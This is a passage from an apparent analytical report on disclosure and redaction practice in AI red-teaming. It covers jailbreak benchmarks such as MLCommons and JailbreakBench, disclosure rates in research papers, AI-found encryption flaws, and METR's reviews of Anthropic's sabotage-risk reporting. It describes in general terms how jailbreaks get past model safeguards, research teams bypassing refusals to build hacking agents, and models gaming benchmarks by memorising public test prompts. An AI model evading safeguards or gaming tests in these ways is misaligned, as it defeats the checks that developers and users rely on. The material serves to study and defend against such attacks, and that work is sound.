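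A safe harbour has a drawback for developers, since someone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. A company could reduce this problem with clear rules, such as requiring testers to stop once they have shown that the flaw exists and to report it within a few days. Someone who has spent three weeks extracting answers about explosives and never reported anything would then have a weak claim to protection.

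A standard report could also create a new hazard if it required every finder to attach the model's full reply. This does little harm when a jailbreak produces insults, but when it produces a weapons procedure, the form should require only the prompt and a general description, and let a named specialist request the rest. A central office that received all these reports would hold unfixed jailbreaks for many models, so it would attract thieves.

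### How often researchers tell the developer

Published papers rarely mention reporting flaws to those who can fix them. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology from 2019 to 2024, and none stated that its authors had carried out coordinated disclosure. Many of the papers dealt with old models or ones the researchers had trained themselves, so sometimes nobody needed to be told. But papers on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, did not mention disclosure either.

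Researchers may have reported a flaw, perhaps by email, without mentioning it in their paper. Lent and colleagues also searched for terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor", so their sample may not represent jailbreak papers well. They cite a good example of disclosure from outside the sample. Carlini and colleagues worked out how to steal part of a commercial language model, reported this to OpenAI, and published in 2024 after the company had responded.

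Computer security researchers seem more used to reporting what they do. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 1,154 papers from the field's four leading conferences in 2024. Responsible disclosure was among the ethical issues researchers discussed most, but they seldom weighed the harms of their work against its benefits.

Even security researchers may not treat a jailbreak as something to report. The revised version of *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 about AI agents that carry out hacking attacks by themselves. Only one paper reported new software vulnerabilities, and its authors told the vendors. Nine teams got past a model's safeguards to make their agents work, and none reported telling the model's developer. Three other teams did contact developers about dangerous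 abilities they had seen.

Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see getting past the safeguards as a by-product of the experiment. This seems plausible, because a team that wants an agent to attack a test network may see the model's refusal as an obstacle rather than something to study. But nine papers is a small sample. Even if a quarter of such teams normally told the developer, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the teams in a random sample of nine did.

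The study also compared 27 papers whose authors released their code or attack prompts with 27 whose authors did not. Happe and Cito counted a countermeasure as concrete if the authors disclosed a flaw to those responsible, restricted access for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

| What the papers reported | Released (27) | Withheld (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that others could misuse the work | 19 | 12 |
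| Took a concrete countermeasure | 4 | 4 |
| Took a concrete countermeasure or gave general security advice | 11 | 7 |

Of the 27 papers in the "withheld" column, 23 never mention release. Those teams may have been worried about misuse, or may not have got round to uploading the code. Only four teams said they had withheld or restricted their work for security reasons, the only concrete countermeasure in that column. The table therefore reveals little about teams that withhold material deliberately, and it doesn't establish that researchers who publish their tools are more responsible than those who keep them private. It does show that keeping code private rarely went with any other effort to help defenders.

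Happe and Cito found that six security conferences reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds in 2026, and four of them asked for or encouraged coordinated disclosure in relevant cases. Happe and Cito also want authors to report jailbreaks to model developers, and they worry that authors can satisfy most current rules by describing a danger without doing anything about it. Conferences could address this by asking authors whom they told, when, and what happened next.

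### The encryption flaws of December 2026

No single vendor could patch the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. Everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reported that American and British authorities had been aiming to upgrade to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031.

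The companies told the US government rather than a vendor. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks had been going on since the summer, with Google involved to a lesser extent. The companies thought they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. The government asked them to pause the work. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it.

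Telling a government is different from telling a vendor, because the government may want to use the flaw. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. Soghoian (2026) argued in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the US process for deciding whether to reveal flaws favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He also asked whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer. In this case the agency did issue a warning, and VandeHei reported that it came sooner than even the companies had expected.

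On 2 December the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to switch to post-quantum encryption faster. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quoted the agency's explanation that AI companies had come forward to "responsibly disclose" discoveries about encryption in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that three US agencies also issued a joint statement denying any "immediate and widespread threat".

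Nobody said which methods were affected, so people guessed, and Soghoian collected some of the guesses. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet company, said it had been briefed and advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption on the web were affected. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Schneier, a security expert, passed on a source's claim that one widely used method was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use this word differently from most people. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

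CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) described how speculation grew more dire in the absence of information. Some people feared that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Caputo and colleagues reported that bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose sharply.

Secrecy about the methods was only one cause of this. Rumours also spread that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a mathematical problem that bears on encryption. On 30 November, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on some of the new quantum-resistant standards, and many people confused it with the unpublished findings. The government's communication didn't help. NIST (2026), the agency that sets US civilian encryption standards, posted a short statement late on 3 December. According to Soghoian, the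 agency named no affected methods, did not seem to address the private findings, and did not link to the statement from its home page.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not clear up the confusion between the two sets of findings until 5 December. They could have done so on 2 December at little extra risk, since they gave the explanation anyway. Better coordination would probably have prevented some of the panic without revealing any more of the mathematics.

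The companies had stronger reasons to withhold the methods. Attackers now have to find the weaknesses themselves, although two separate discoveries suggest that others could find them too. Meanwhile, defenders can replace the old encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace it in their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Soghoian worries that a rushed replacement could be expensive and take important systems down, but publishing the methods would have forced people to hurry even more.

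According to the NSA, hostile countries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so timing matters. New encryption protects only messages sent after the switch. A hospital that switches in mid-2027 instead of at the end of 2030 protects three and a half more years of messages. For older messages that have already been copied, secrecy about the attack may be the only protection left. These are reasons to warn people early but delay publishing the methods. The months of private talks therefore did some harm, because most organisations kept using the old encryption. With an earlier warning, some of them would have started switching sooner, but other countries would also have learned that there was something to find.

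Whether to name the affected methods is harder to decide. Naming them would help administrators decide what to replace first, but it would also show attackers where to look. The NSA may already have partly revealed them, because its guidance told operators to remove several specific methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected encryption library, used that guidance to infer which kind of encryption the discovery might affect. If he is right, capable attackers can probably make the same inference but a hospital's IT department may not, so withholding the names would mostly hurt defenders.

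Anthropic had published an earlier finding much more freely. In July 2026 it described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. CyberScoop reported that the attack halved the method's effective key strength. HAWK was still under review as a possible US standard, and such reviews are meant to find weaknesses before people depend on the method. Publishing the attack therefore had an obvious benefit and put few people at risk.

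In response to the December findings, Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access, tightened security around their most capable models, and strengthened safeguards against using their models to develop similar attacks. They are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the technical chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency had called the discovery new and valid, although the agency had learned of it from the NSA.

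The companies have not given a date for publishing the methods, or said what would have to happen first. They could promise to review the decision to withhold them every six months with cryptographers who don't work for the companies or the government. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of the findings now.

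## What to leave out of a published report

When Anthropic and OpenAI announced the encryption weaknesses, they disclosed little more than that the weaknesses exist. Most red-team reports can include much more, so their writers have to decide sentence by sentence what to remove. Redaction can mean blacking out parts of a document before others see it, or milder changes such as making those parts more general.

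### Degrees of redaction

Suppose a draft of the paper by Ana and her colleagues contains this sentence: "The template got Chatbot X to give a full method for making chemical Y in 34 of 50 attempts." The team could delete it, but then readers wouldn't know anything was missing. It could replace the chemical's name with a placeholder such as "name removed", so that readers can see the cut and still learn the success rate. It could describe only the class of attack, writing that a reusable template got a chatbot to give instructions for a dangerous chemical. It could also pool its results, reporting that such templates worked on six chatbots in 22% of attempts. The public would then learn that the problem is widespread without attackers learning which chatbot to try. Or the team could wait to publish the original sentence until the developer has fixed the fault.

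The right choice depends on the hazard. Pooling works well against attention hazards because it hides which target is weakest. A placeholder can protect a specific fact if readers can't work out what it stands for. Delay suits a prompt that a developer will soon block, but not the method for making the chemical, which will be just as dangerous next year. Silent deletion is the hardest on readers because they can't ask about a passage they don't know existed.

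### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed sorting the contents of reports on biological safety tests, including red-teaming exercises, into three tiers. Under this deliberately cautious scheme, information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create a hazard there.

| Tier | Who sees it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
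| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific field, outline of the methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested*, sample tasks*, method of analysis*, main findings*, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat models*, detailed methods, detailed analysis of the results*, outline of how testers enhanced the model* |
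| 3 | Only those who need it to deal with the risk, such as the model's developer | Weaknesses of specific models*, training data, private datasets |

A threat model describes who might do harm and how. The asterisks mark information whose tier can depend on the result. For example, if a team plans to publish its main findings but then discovers an exploitable weakness in the model, the Forum advises waiting until someone has fixed it. This is sensible, but it also gives a developer a chance to reclassify an embarrassing result. A team could guard against this by listing the results that would change the tier before the test and giving the list to an outsider.

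The Forum advises against naming a model with a seriously dangerous weakness, but it also favours naming any model that is already publicly available, even if this adds some hazard, because outside security experts can then help. A popular chatbot could easily fit both descriptions, and the team would have to use its own judgement.

Details of a specific weakness can move out of Tier 3 once the developer has patched it, or after a set time. The Forum suggests 12 months as an example, about four times the longest notice that Lent and colleagues advise. A fixed date stops a slow developer from keeping a weakness secret forever. But an unpatched open-weight model is no safer after that date, so the team should still check what the weakness could do before publishing it.

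The Forum's experts disagreed about whether to publish the details of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best, for instance by giving it tools or extra training. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one, so many experts wanted these details to be public. Others worried that the details would show someone misusing the model how to get more out of it. Without a consensus, the Forum put the details in Tier 2. It suggested that public reports could still include the number of hours testers spent, or name a general approach such as the use of tools.

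### What a reader needs in order to judge a test

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies and drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard with 28 criteria. It is based on what a reader needs to know, whereas the Forum's tiers are based on what might be dangerous to publish. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The standard covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. It would need some changes for red-teaming exercises, but most of the criteria would still apply.

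A reader needs to know which threat the test is about, and what score would be evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. The report should give at least one sample question with an answer, state the number of questions, and describe who wrote and checked the answer key. It should identify the model version, the safeguards that were on, and any attempts to get round them. The results should include a margin of error and a comparison, preferably with human experts. Readers should also learn what evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether anyone involved disagreed with it.

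A score can mislead readers if the report leaves out how often the model refused and how refusals were graded. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test where human experts average 70%. That sounds reassuring, but if the model refused half of the questions and the graders marked each refusal as wrong, it answered 80% of the remaining questions correctly. Someone who bypassed the refusals might then have an assistant better than the experts.

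Very little on this list would help an attacker. The number of questions, the graders' qualifications and the margin of error are all safe to print, so developers can't cite information hazards as a reason to omit them. The list conflicts with the Forum's tiers mostly over elicitation. To get full marks under STREAM, a developer has to describe elicitation in detail, including the limits on time and computing power and, if possible, some of the prompts.

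McCaslin and colleagues let a developer omit a sensitive detail without losing marks if its report confirms that it gave the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party vouches for it in the report. One of their invented examples also shows how much a report can safely convey. The developer in it says that its red team tried 47 jailbreak techniques and spent 240 hours developing its methods, but doesn't describe any of them.

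STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can get full marks if it gives readers enough information to see that the test is bad.

### The MLCommons benchmark

In October 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* applied many of these ideas. MLCommons ran about 12,000 of its own public test prompts through 12 models, kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely, and ranked them by how many models had answered safely. This favoured clearly harmful requests that most models refused. Two reviewers then chose 24 prompts from the top 75 in each of eleven hazard categories, which made 264 "seed" prompts.

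Eight open-weight models received each seed in its plain form and again as part of a jailbreak. MLCommons used twelve known attacks and dropped one from the analysis because the automated judges couldn't score it properly. It then calculated what it calls the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers without an attack − share of safe answers under attack

Overall, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. It rose much more steeply for some of the hazards that models usually refuse, going from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes, from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons, and from 5.21% to 14.78% for child sexual exploitation. It fell slightly for sexual content.

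| Subject | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Names, with an overall grade and resilience gap for each | Each model's results by hazard and by type of attack |
| Hazards | Results pooled across the eight models | Attack prompts and the models' answers |
| Attacks | Broad categories, with pooled success rates | Which attacks it used, how it paired them with seeds, and the code |
| Scoring | Rubric, rules, stages and measured error rates | The judge models, their instructions and their thresholds |

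Details of the judges would be of little use to a weapon-maker, but a developer could use them to tune a model to score well with the judges without making it safer.

To calculate a grade, MLCommons divides a model's rate of unsafe answers by that of a reference model. A result between 0.5 and 1.5 counts as Good, so one Good model can give unsafe answers almost three times as often as another. Such coarse grades may make the results easier to read, but they do little to hide the weakest model from attackers, because the same paper charts each model's overall rate of safe answers before and after the attacks.

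### Judging by the worst realistic harm

MLCommons treated each decision to publish as irreversible, and judged the material by the worst harm it could realistically cause, not the typical harm. For each hazard it considered:

- how severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether anyone could reverse it
- whether the content has any lawful use
- whether attackers mainly lack information or physical materials
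- how skilled the people likely to act on it are

These criteria explain why MLCommons is strictest about weapons, for which it expects to publish only pooled results. It plans to publish each model's score on child sexual exploitation, even though that category fails the test of lawful use. The scores contain no abuse material, and organisations that respond to such abuse could use them. They would also show offenders which model to download, but MLCommons evidently thought that the organisations would gain more.

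Judging by the worst case has a practical advantage over roughly estimating the added harm, because it doesn't require probabilities that nobody has. Its weakness is that MLCommons gives no rule for when a harm becomes too unlikely to count as "realistic". A reviewer with enough imagination can connect almost any document to a disaster, so reviewers at another organisation could apply the same criteria and withhold far more.

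### No fine-grained scores without error margins

A member organisation argued that such scores need a margin of error, because anyone who publishes results this sensitive has a duty to get them right. MLCommons cannot meet that condition yet, so it withheld each model's scores for all eleven hazards, including harmless-sounding ones such as defamation.

The small samples are part of the problem. Each model answered only 24 plain seeds per hazard, so one answer moves its baseline score by more than four percentage points. Even the pooled weapons baseline of 3.65% comes from only seven unsafe answers out of 192.

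The automated judges are a bigger problem. When MLCommons compared their verdicts with human labels, it found that they had missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, they would have flagged at least 37.9% of the answers in the benchmark, even if all of them were safe, but they flagged only 18.65% under attack. The answers in the comparison must therefore have been harder to judge than those in the benchmark, perhaps because fewer were plain refusals, and nobody can say how far off the main results are. MLCommons warns against treating those results as precise. Because it published the judges' error rates, outsiders can discover this problem without seeing any attack prompts.

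MLCommons also consulted outside experts about what to release, circulating its preliminary results and disclosure plan to them, and gave the models' developers 14 days' notice. It took part in a joint contribution on responsible disclosure to ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of an international series of standards on testing AI, and plans to contribute more. If such a standard eventually includes disclosure rules, makers of future benchmarks won't have to invent their own.

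### What readers lose

Outsiders can't fully check a claim when a report leaves out the evidence. Three of the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, which would be a good sign for their safeguards. They may have failed to understand the disguised requests, in which case a more capable model with the same safeguards could be easy to break. Or the judges may have failed to understand disguised answers, in which case the models were less safe than they seemed. Someone with the transcripts could read a few dozen and get a fair idea of which explanation is right, but a customer who has only the published scores can't tell whether to trust these models.

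Redaction may also remove an author's doubts along with the evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an August 2026 report in which Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. An outside evaluator calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but most readers would probably have imagined a lower number. A writer who has to cut the evidence for an estimate can usually still print the range.

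### Letting an outsider read the full version

A reviewer who has the complete text can tell the public whether the cuts matter. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, did this in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's report concerned the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. The public version had five cuts, each with a footnote giving a reason. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, and whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's. It also checked whether any cut affected its own disagreements with the report.

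Anthropic had attributed four of the cuts to intellectual property. METR found that one of these passages contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. The fifth cut was for "public safety", and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Otherwise it supported the cuts, and said that the redacted material had not greatly influenced its conclusions. These are minor corrections, but they show that the labels on redactions aren't always accurate, and ordinary readers couldn't have found the errors.

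METR did not review the choice of what to include in the report. Anthropic had told METR privately that one set of experiments, on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. An omission like this leaves no visible redaction, so a reviewer needs access to more than the unredacted report to find it. For an earlier pilot, METR (2025) also used internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

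METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) shows how much a company can still remove from a report. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason mixes safety with commercial advantage, and readers cannot tell how much each mattered.

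METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR also acknowledged that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure about them. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, so the public lost more here than it did from the five cuts in the sabotage report.

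### Evaluators' rights to publish

An outside review is much less useful if the company can suppress it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto the team's conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

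Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment that METR published in November. This is a broad power, since almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. METR's main protection was its right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

OpenAI has supported independent testing of its models before release since GPT-4. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, the material left out of its report included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist about OpenAI's assurances. Sato, who works at METR, said the cuts had not affected the report's conclusions or tone, and that a review by OpenAI was reasonable for a report METR hadn't intended as formal oversight.

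A company could also reserve the right to ask an evaluator to delay publication. A request is weaker than a veto, though an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse. A maximum length for any delay would make it less awkward to refuse.

METR has been willing to criticise a company that gives it access. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with AI research, and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, it objected that Anthropic relied on a survey with a small sample. Still, METR did all of these reviews, and it needs the companies' cooperation to do more. A second evaluator would sometimes disagree with METR, which would help readers judge how much to rely on either.

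A brief note about redactions can also help readers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a one-sentence statement that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the conclusions. A red-team report could open by listing the number of cuts, the reason for each, and the name of anyone who has read the full version. Legislators have begun to require some of these explanations from developers.

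### How a redacted text can give itself away

Replacing a substance's name with a placeholder may not hide it, because the details left around the name can identify it. For example, a reader can work out that the city in "(name removed) hosted the Summer Olympics in 1900, 1924 and 2024" is Paris.

McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a redacted biology question and answer. They removed the pathogen and the procedure, but left in the type of laboratory and a note that the missing protocol had four steps and ran to about 600 words. These details help a reader judge how difficult the question is. They also give a specialist some idea of what the missing text looked like, so a writer redacting a real protocol might prefer to state only how difficult the question is.

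Other parts of the record may also reveal what the writer has removed. *ADVERSA* withheld the descriptions of two of its five test objectives, but gave their categories and said the objectives came from three public benchmarks. Together, those benchmarks have at most 1,020 entries, and far fewer in any one category. The author also released conversation logs with the attack prompts removed, along with the automated judges' reasons for their scores. Models often repeat a request when they answer it, and a judge may describe the request when explaining a score. Anyone who releases logs like these should check the replies and the judges' explanations as carefully as the prompts.

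Pooled results can leak too. Suppose eight models give unsafe answers to an average of 10% of the questions on one hazard. A later version of the benchmark adds a ninth model, asks all nine the same questions, and reports an average of 12%. Anyone can then work out the new model's rate:

9 × 12% − 8 × 10% = 28%

The benchmark's makers can prevent this by adding several models at once or changing the questions. They should also avoid pooling the scores of only two models, because each developer can use its own score to calculate the other's.

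Some leaks are simple mistakes. A black box drawn over text in a PDF may leave the words underneath for anyone to copy. If authors remove a passage from the second version of a paper while the first is still online, a reader can compare the two and see which passage worried them.

A team can test a redaction by giving the redacted text to a trusted specialist who hasn't seen the original, or to a capable AI model running on the team's own computers, and asking for the missing parts. If the specialist or model works them out from clues in the text, the team needs to cut those clues too. If either could have supplied them from general knowledge without the text, the redaction protects very little, and the team should consider restoring the passage.

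## Publishing red-team datasets openly

Some red teams publish their prompts and the models' answers online with almost no redactions, partly so that others can repeat the work. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) argues that many jailbreak papers could not be reproduced because researchers had withheld the prompts, kept the code private, or tested commercial models that later changed. Websites that collected jailbreaks had also gone offline, making their collections unavailable.

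Stored prompts also let researchers compare defences against identical attacks. Chao and colleagues saved the prompts from an automated attack that had worked for 80% of requests to Vicuna, an open-weight model. When they replayed the prompts with a defence in place, only 4% worked. The same defence reduced the success rate of a popular handwritten template only from 90% to 73%. Two teams that each tested one of these attacks would have reached opposite conclusions about the defence. Replaying old prompts is a weak test of a defence, though, because an attacker who knows about the defence can write new prompts to get round it.

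Developers also use published attacks to train filters, which learn from labelled examples to recognise harmful text. Collecting these examples is expensive. Anthropic paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for its 2022 dataset, and estimated that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. A small company that could not easily afford this can download the dataset instead.

### Conversations with early chatbots

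Anthropic released its red-team dataset in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how 324 American crowdworkers tried to make the company's models say harmful things. Each of the 38,961 records contains the conversation, the tester's plan and rating of the attack's success, and an automated harmfulness score. The testers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. Reviewers labelled a sample by topic, and discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common. Some testers asked about bombs or illegal drugs, but the researchers were not sure these testers knew enough to judge how harmful the answers were.

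The paper lists arguments for and against release. Other researchers could use the data to build filters and study attacks, but someone could also use it to train a deliberately harmful model or find weaknesses in systems already in use. The paper also lists bad press for Anthropic as a drawback. The company decided that the benefits were greater, but admitted that it had decided largely alone and had probably missed important points of view.

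Even this release left some things out. In one group of 916 attacks, testers had tried to get personal information from the models. The researchers ran a program to find addresses, phone numbers and similar details throughout the dataset, and removed every record it flagged, although the model had made up some of the details they checked. They also kept their harmfulness classifier private.

Anyone can download the data from GitHub. Anthropic tells people in the documentation not to train harmful models on it, but has no practical way to stop them. The company does not update the dataset, and the models in it are long obsolete. Its remaining value is probably as training material for filters and as a record of how people without special skills attack a chatbot.

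The organisers of a public exercise at DEF CON in August 2023 planned a slower release. According to Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31*, researchers could have the data within weeks if they agreed to delay their papers until February 2024, let the event's stakeholders review the papers first, and then delete their copies of the data. The public would get the full dataset a year after the event. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers. The exercise produced 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*.

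The organisers removed the models' names, which made the weakest model harder to identify but also made the results harder to interpret. According to the organisers' report, partly reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied models with extra layers of protection. A failure rate for the whole event would therefore not describe any product that people could use. The organisers called the dataset "semi-public" and suggested that developers use it to measure, for example, how often a model refuses. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) still cited data from the 2023 event and its 2024 successor.

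A competition at a 2024 academic conference avoided dangerous answers by having teams try to make a model reveal a secret string of text, which other teams had set up defences to protect. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* reports that attackers got past every defence at least once, and that the organisers compiled more than 137,000 entries for future research. The secret strings are useless to a criminal, though some of the tricks used to extract them may also work for harmful purposes.

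### JailbreakBench and WMDP

JailbreakBench, also from 2024, is closer to a working collection of attacks. It has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, such as writing a phishing email or planning a fake charity. Chao and colleagues paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, to catch models that refuse too much. Other researchers can submit new attacks to its public repository. Within two months of the first version, other teams, including the Google team behind Gemini 1.5, were using parts of the benchmark.

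Chao and colleagues showed their prompts and results to leading AI companies before publishing. They argued that the code for most attacks was already public, that people could find most of the information in the answers with a search engine, and that developers could use the prompts to train more resistant models. The search engine argument was reasonable for these 100 requests and the models of the time, but it is weaker for a model from 2026, which might give a correct explanation that would take an expert days to assemble from public sources.

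One result suggests, though not conclusively, that publicity leads to fixes. The popular handwritten template that worked well on Vicuna failed on every request to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Chao and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably patched it because it was so widely known. But the template also failed every time on Meta's Llama 2, which refused more than 60% of the harmless requests as well. A template can therefore fail because a model is overcautious, even if nobody has patched the model against it.

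*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) took a more careful approach to dangerous subjects. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover knowledge that comes before a dangerous step, is closely related to it, or forms one part of it. The makers then removed sensitive information and anything subject to export controls.

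Suppose an examiner wants to know whether someone could rob a particular bank, but doesn't want to publish the plans of its vault. The examiner could instead ask how locks work, which tools cut steel, and how alarms detect movement. A low score would be more informative than a high one, because someone who knows none of this is unlikely to manage the robbery, while someone who knows all of it might still fail.

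WMDP is also meant to test unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. After successful unlearning, a model should do badly on WMDP but as well as before on tests of general knowledge. However, a low score doesn't always mean that the knowledge is gone. A revised version of *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023), which describes WMDP as having 3,668 questions, used the chemistry section to test a safety system. The model was instructed to answer at random if a question might involve anything dangerous. Its accuracy fell, but it still had the same knowledge as before.

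Developers still use WMDP. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes results on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions. The testing software calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answer labels and picks the highest. The model doesn't have to write an answer, so one that would refuse the question in a chat can still get it right. According to the report, the scores don't show whether a model would help someone in conversation or could use its knowledge in a task with many steps.

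### An audit of the repositories

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (March 2026), Chu, Shen and colleagues examined 31 such datasets, all benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024, and spent more than 220 hours trying to run the code. Only two (6%) had suitable ethical guidance in their online repositories. Most of the accompanying papers discussed ethics, but someone who downloads the data may never open the paper.

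Thirteen of the benchmarks behind the 6% figure test hallucination, which is when a model makes things up, and many of those may contain nothing that calls for a warning. But of the nine jailbreak benchmarks with public repositories, at least seven had no guidance, since only two benchmarks of any kind had it.

Chu and colleagues looked most closely at JailbreakBench. Its repository held 1,803 responses from four models under five kinds of attack, 940 of them labelled as successful jailbreaks. The responses were in plain text under the MIT licence, which lets people copy, change and reuse material almost without restriction. The repository had no usage warning or access controls. They concluded that some benchmarks were in effect "unguarded attack resources".

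This shows the researchers were careless about presentation, but it doesn't show that the files have hurt anyone. Chu and colleagues did not look for cases of misuse. They counted 366 stars on the main repository and 68 on the one holding the responses, but a star only means a GitHub user has bookmarked the page. They rightly point out that nobody can count everyone who viewed or copied the files.

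Much of the content is also fairly mild. The examples in the audit are defamatory articles, phishing instructions and scripts for manipulating people. Chao and colleagues limited each answer to 150 tokens (roughly 110 words) by default, which is enough for a phishing email but too short for most technical procedures. The 940 successes answer at most 100 different requests, an average of more than nine answers per request, so many of them must contain similar information.

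Some of the 940 may not be harmful at all. When Chao and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels, it wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless examples and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones. If the same error rates apply to the repository, and *H* is the true number of harmful answers, then

0.945*H* + 0.116(1,803 − *H*) = 940

This gives about 880 harmful answers in the repository. Of the 940 answers the judge flagged, about 830 would be harmful and about 110 would be false alarms. These estimates are rough because the error rates come from only 300 examples.

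The answers probably add little harm, since a fraudster can easily get a phishing email elsewhere. The prompts may matter more, because some could still work on old open-weight models. Publishing a 2026 model's full answers about pathogens in plain text under the same licence would be much more dangerous, because they could reveal information that no search engine would find.

Chu and colleagues recommend prominent warnings and guidelines for responsible use. These would help honest users, especially those who would rather not read the material, but they wouldn't stop an attacker. Only restricting access could do that, and it would make little sense to restrict a file of phishing emails that thousands of people may already have.

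The audit also found that open benchmarks are less reproducible than supporters of openness hope. Only 39% of the benchmarks had code that ran without changes, and 68% had code that the testers could get running within four hours. Some programs failed because they used commands that a new version of a software library no longer accepted, and the two testers fixed them in different ways. Two research teams could therefore name the same benchmark but run slightly different tests. Stored answers partly solve this problem because readers can inspect them without running anything, which is a good reason to publish at least the harmless ones.

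### When the test becomes training data

Public prompts also become less useful for testing once they enter training data, which is partly why MLCommons withholds its own. A model trained on them, whether by accident or deliberately, may learn to refuse those prompts without getting better at refusing similar ones. This would raise its score without making its users safer.

An evaluator can check for this by writing new prompts that are as difficult as the public ones:

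contamination gap = refusal rate on public prompts − refusal rate on new prompts

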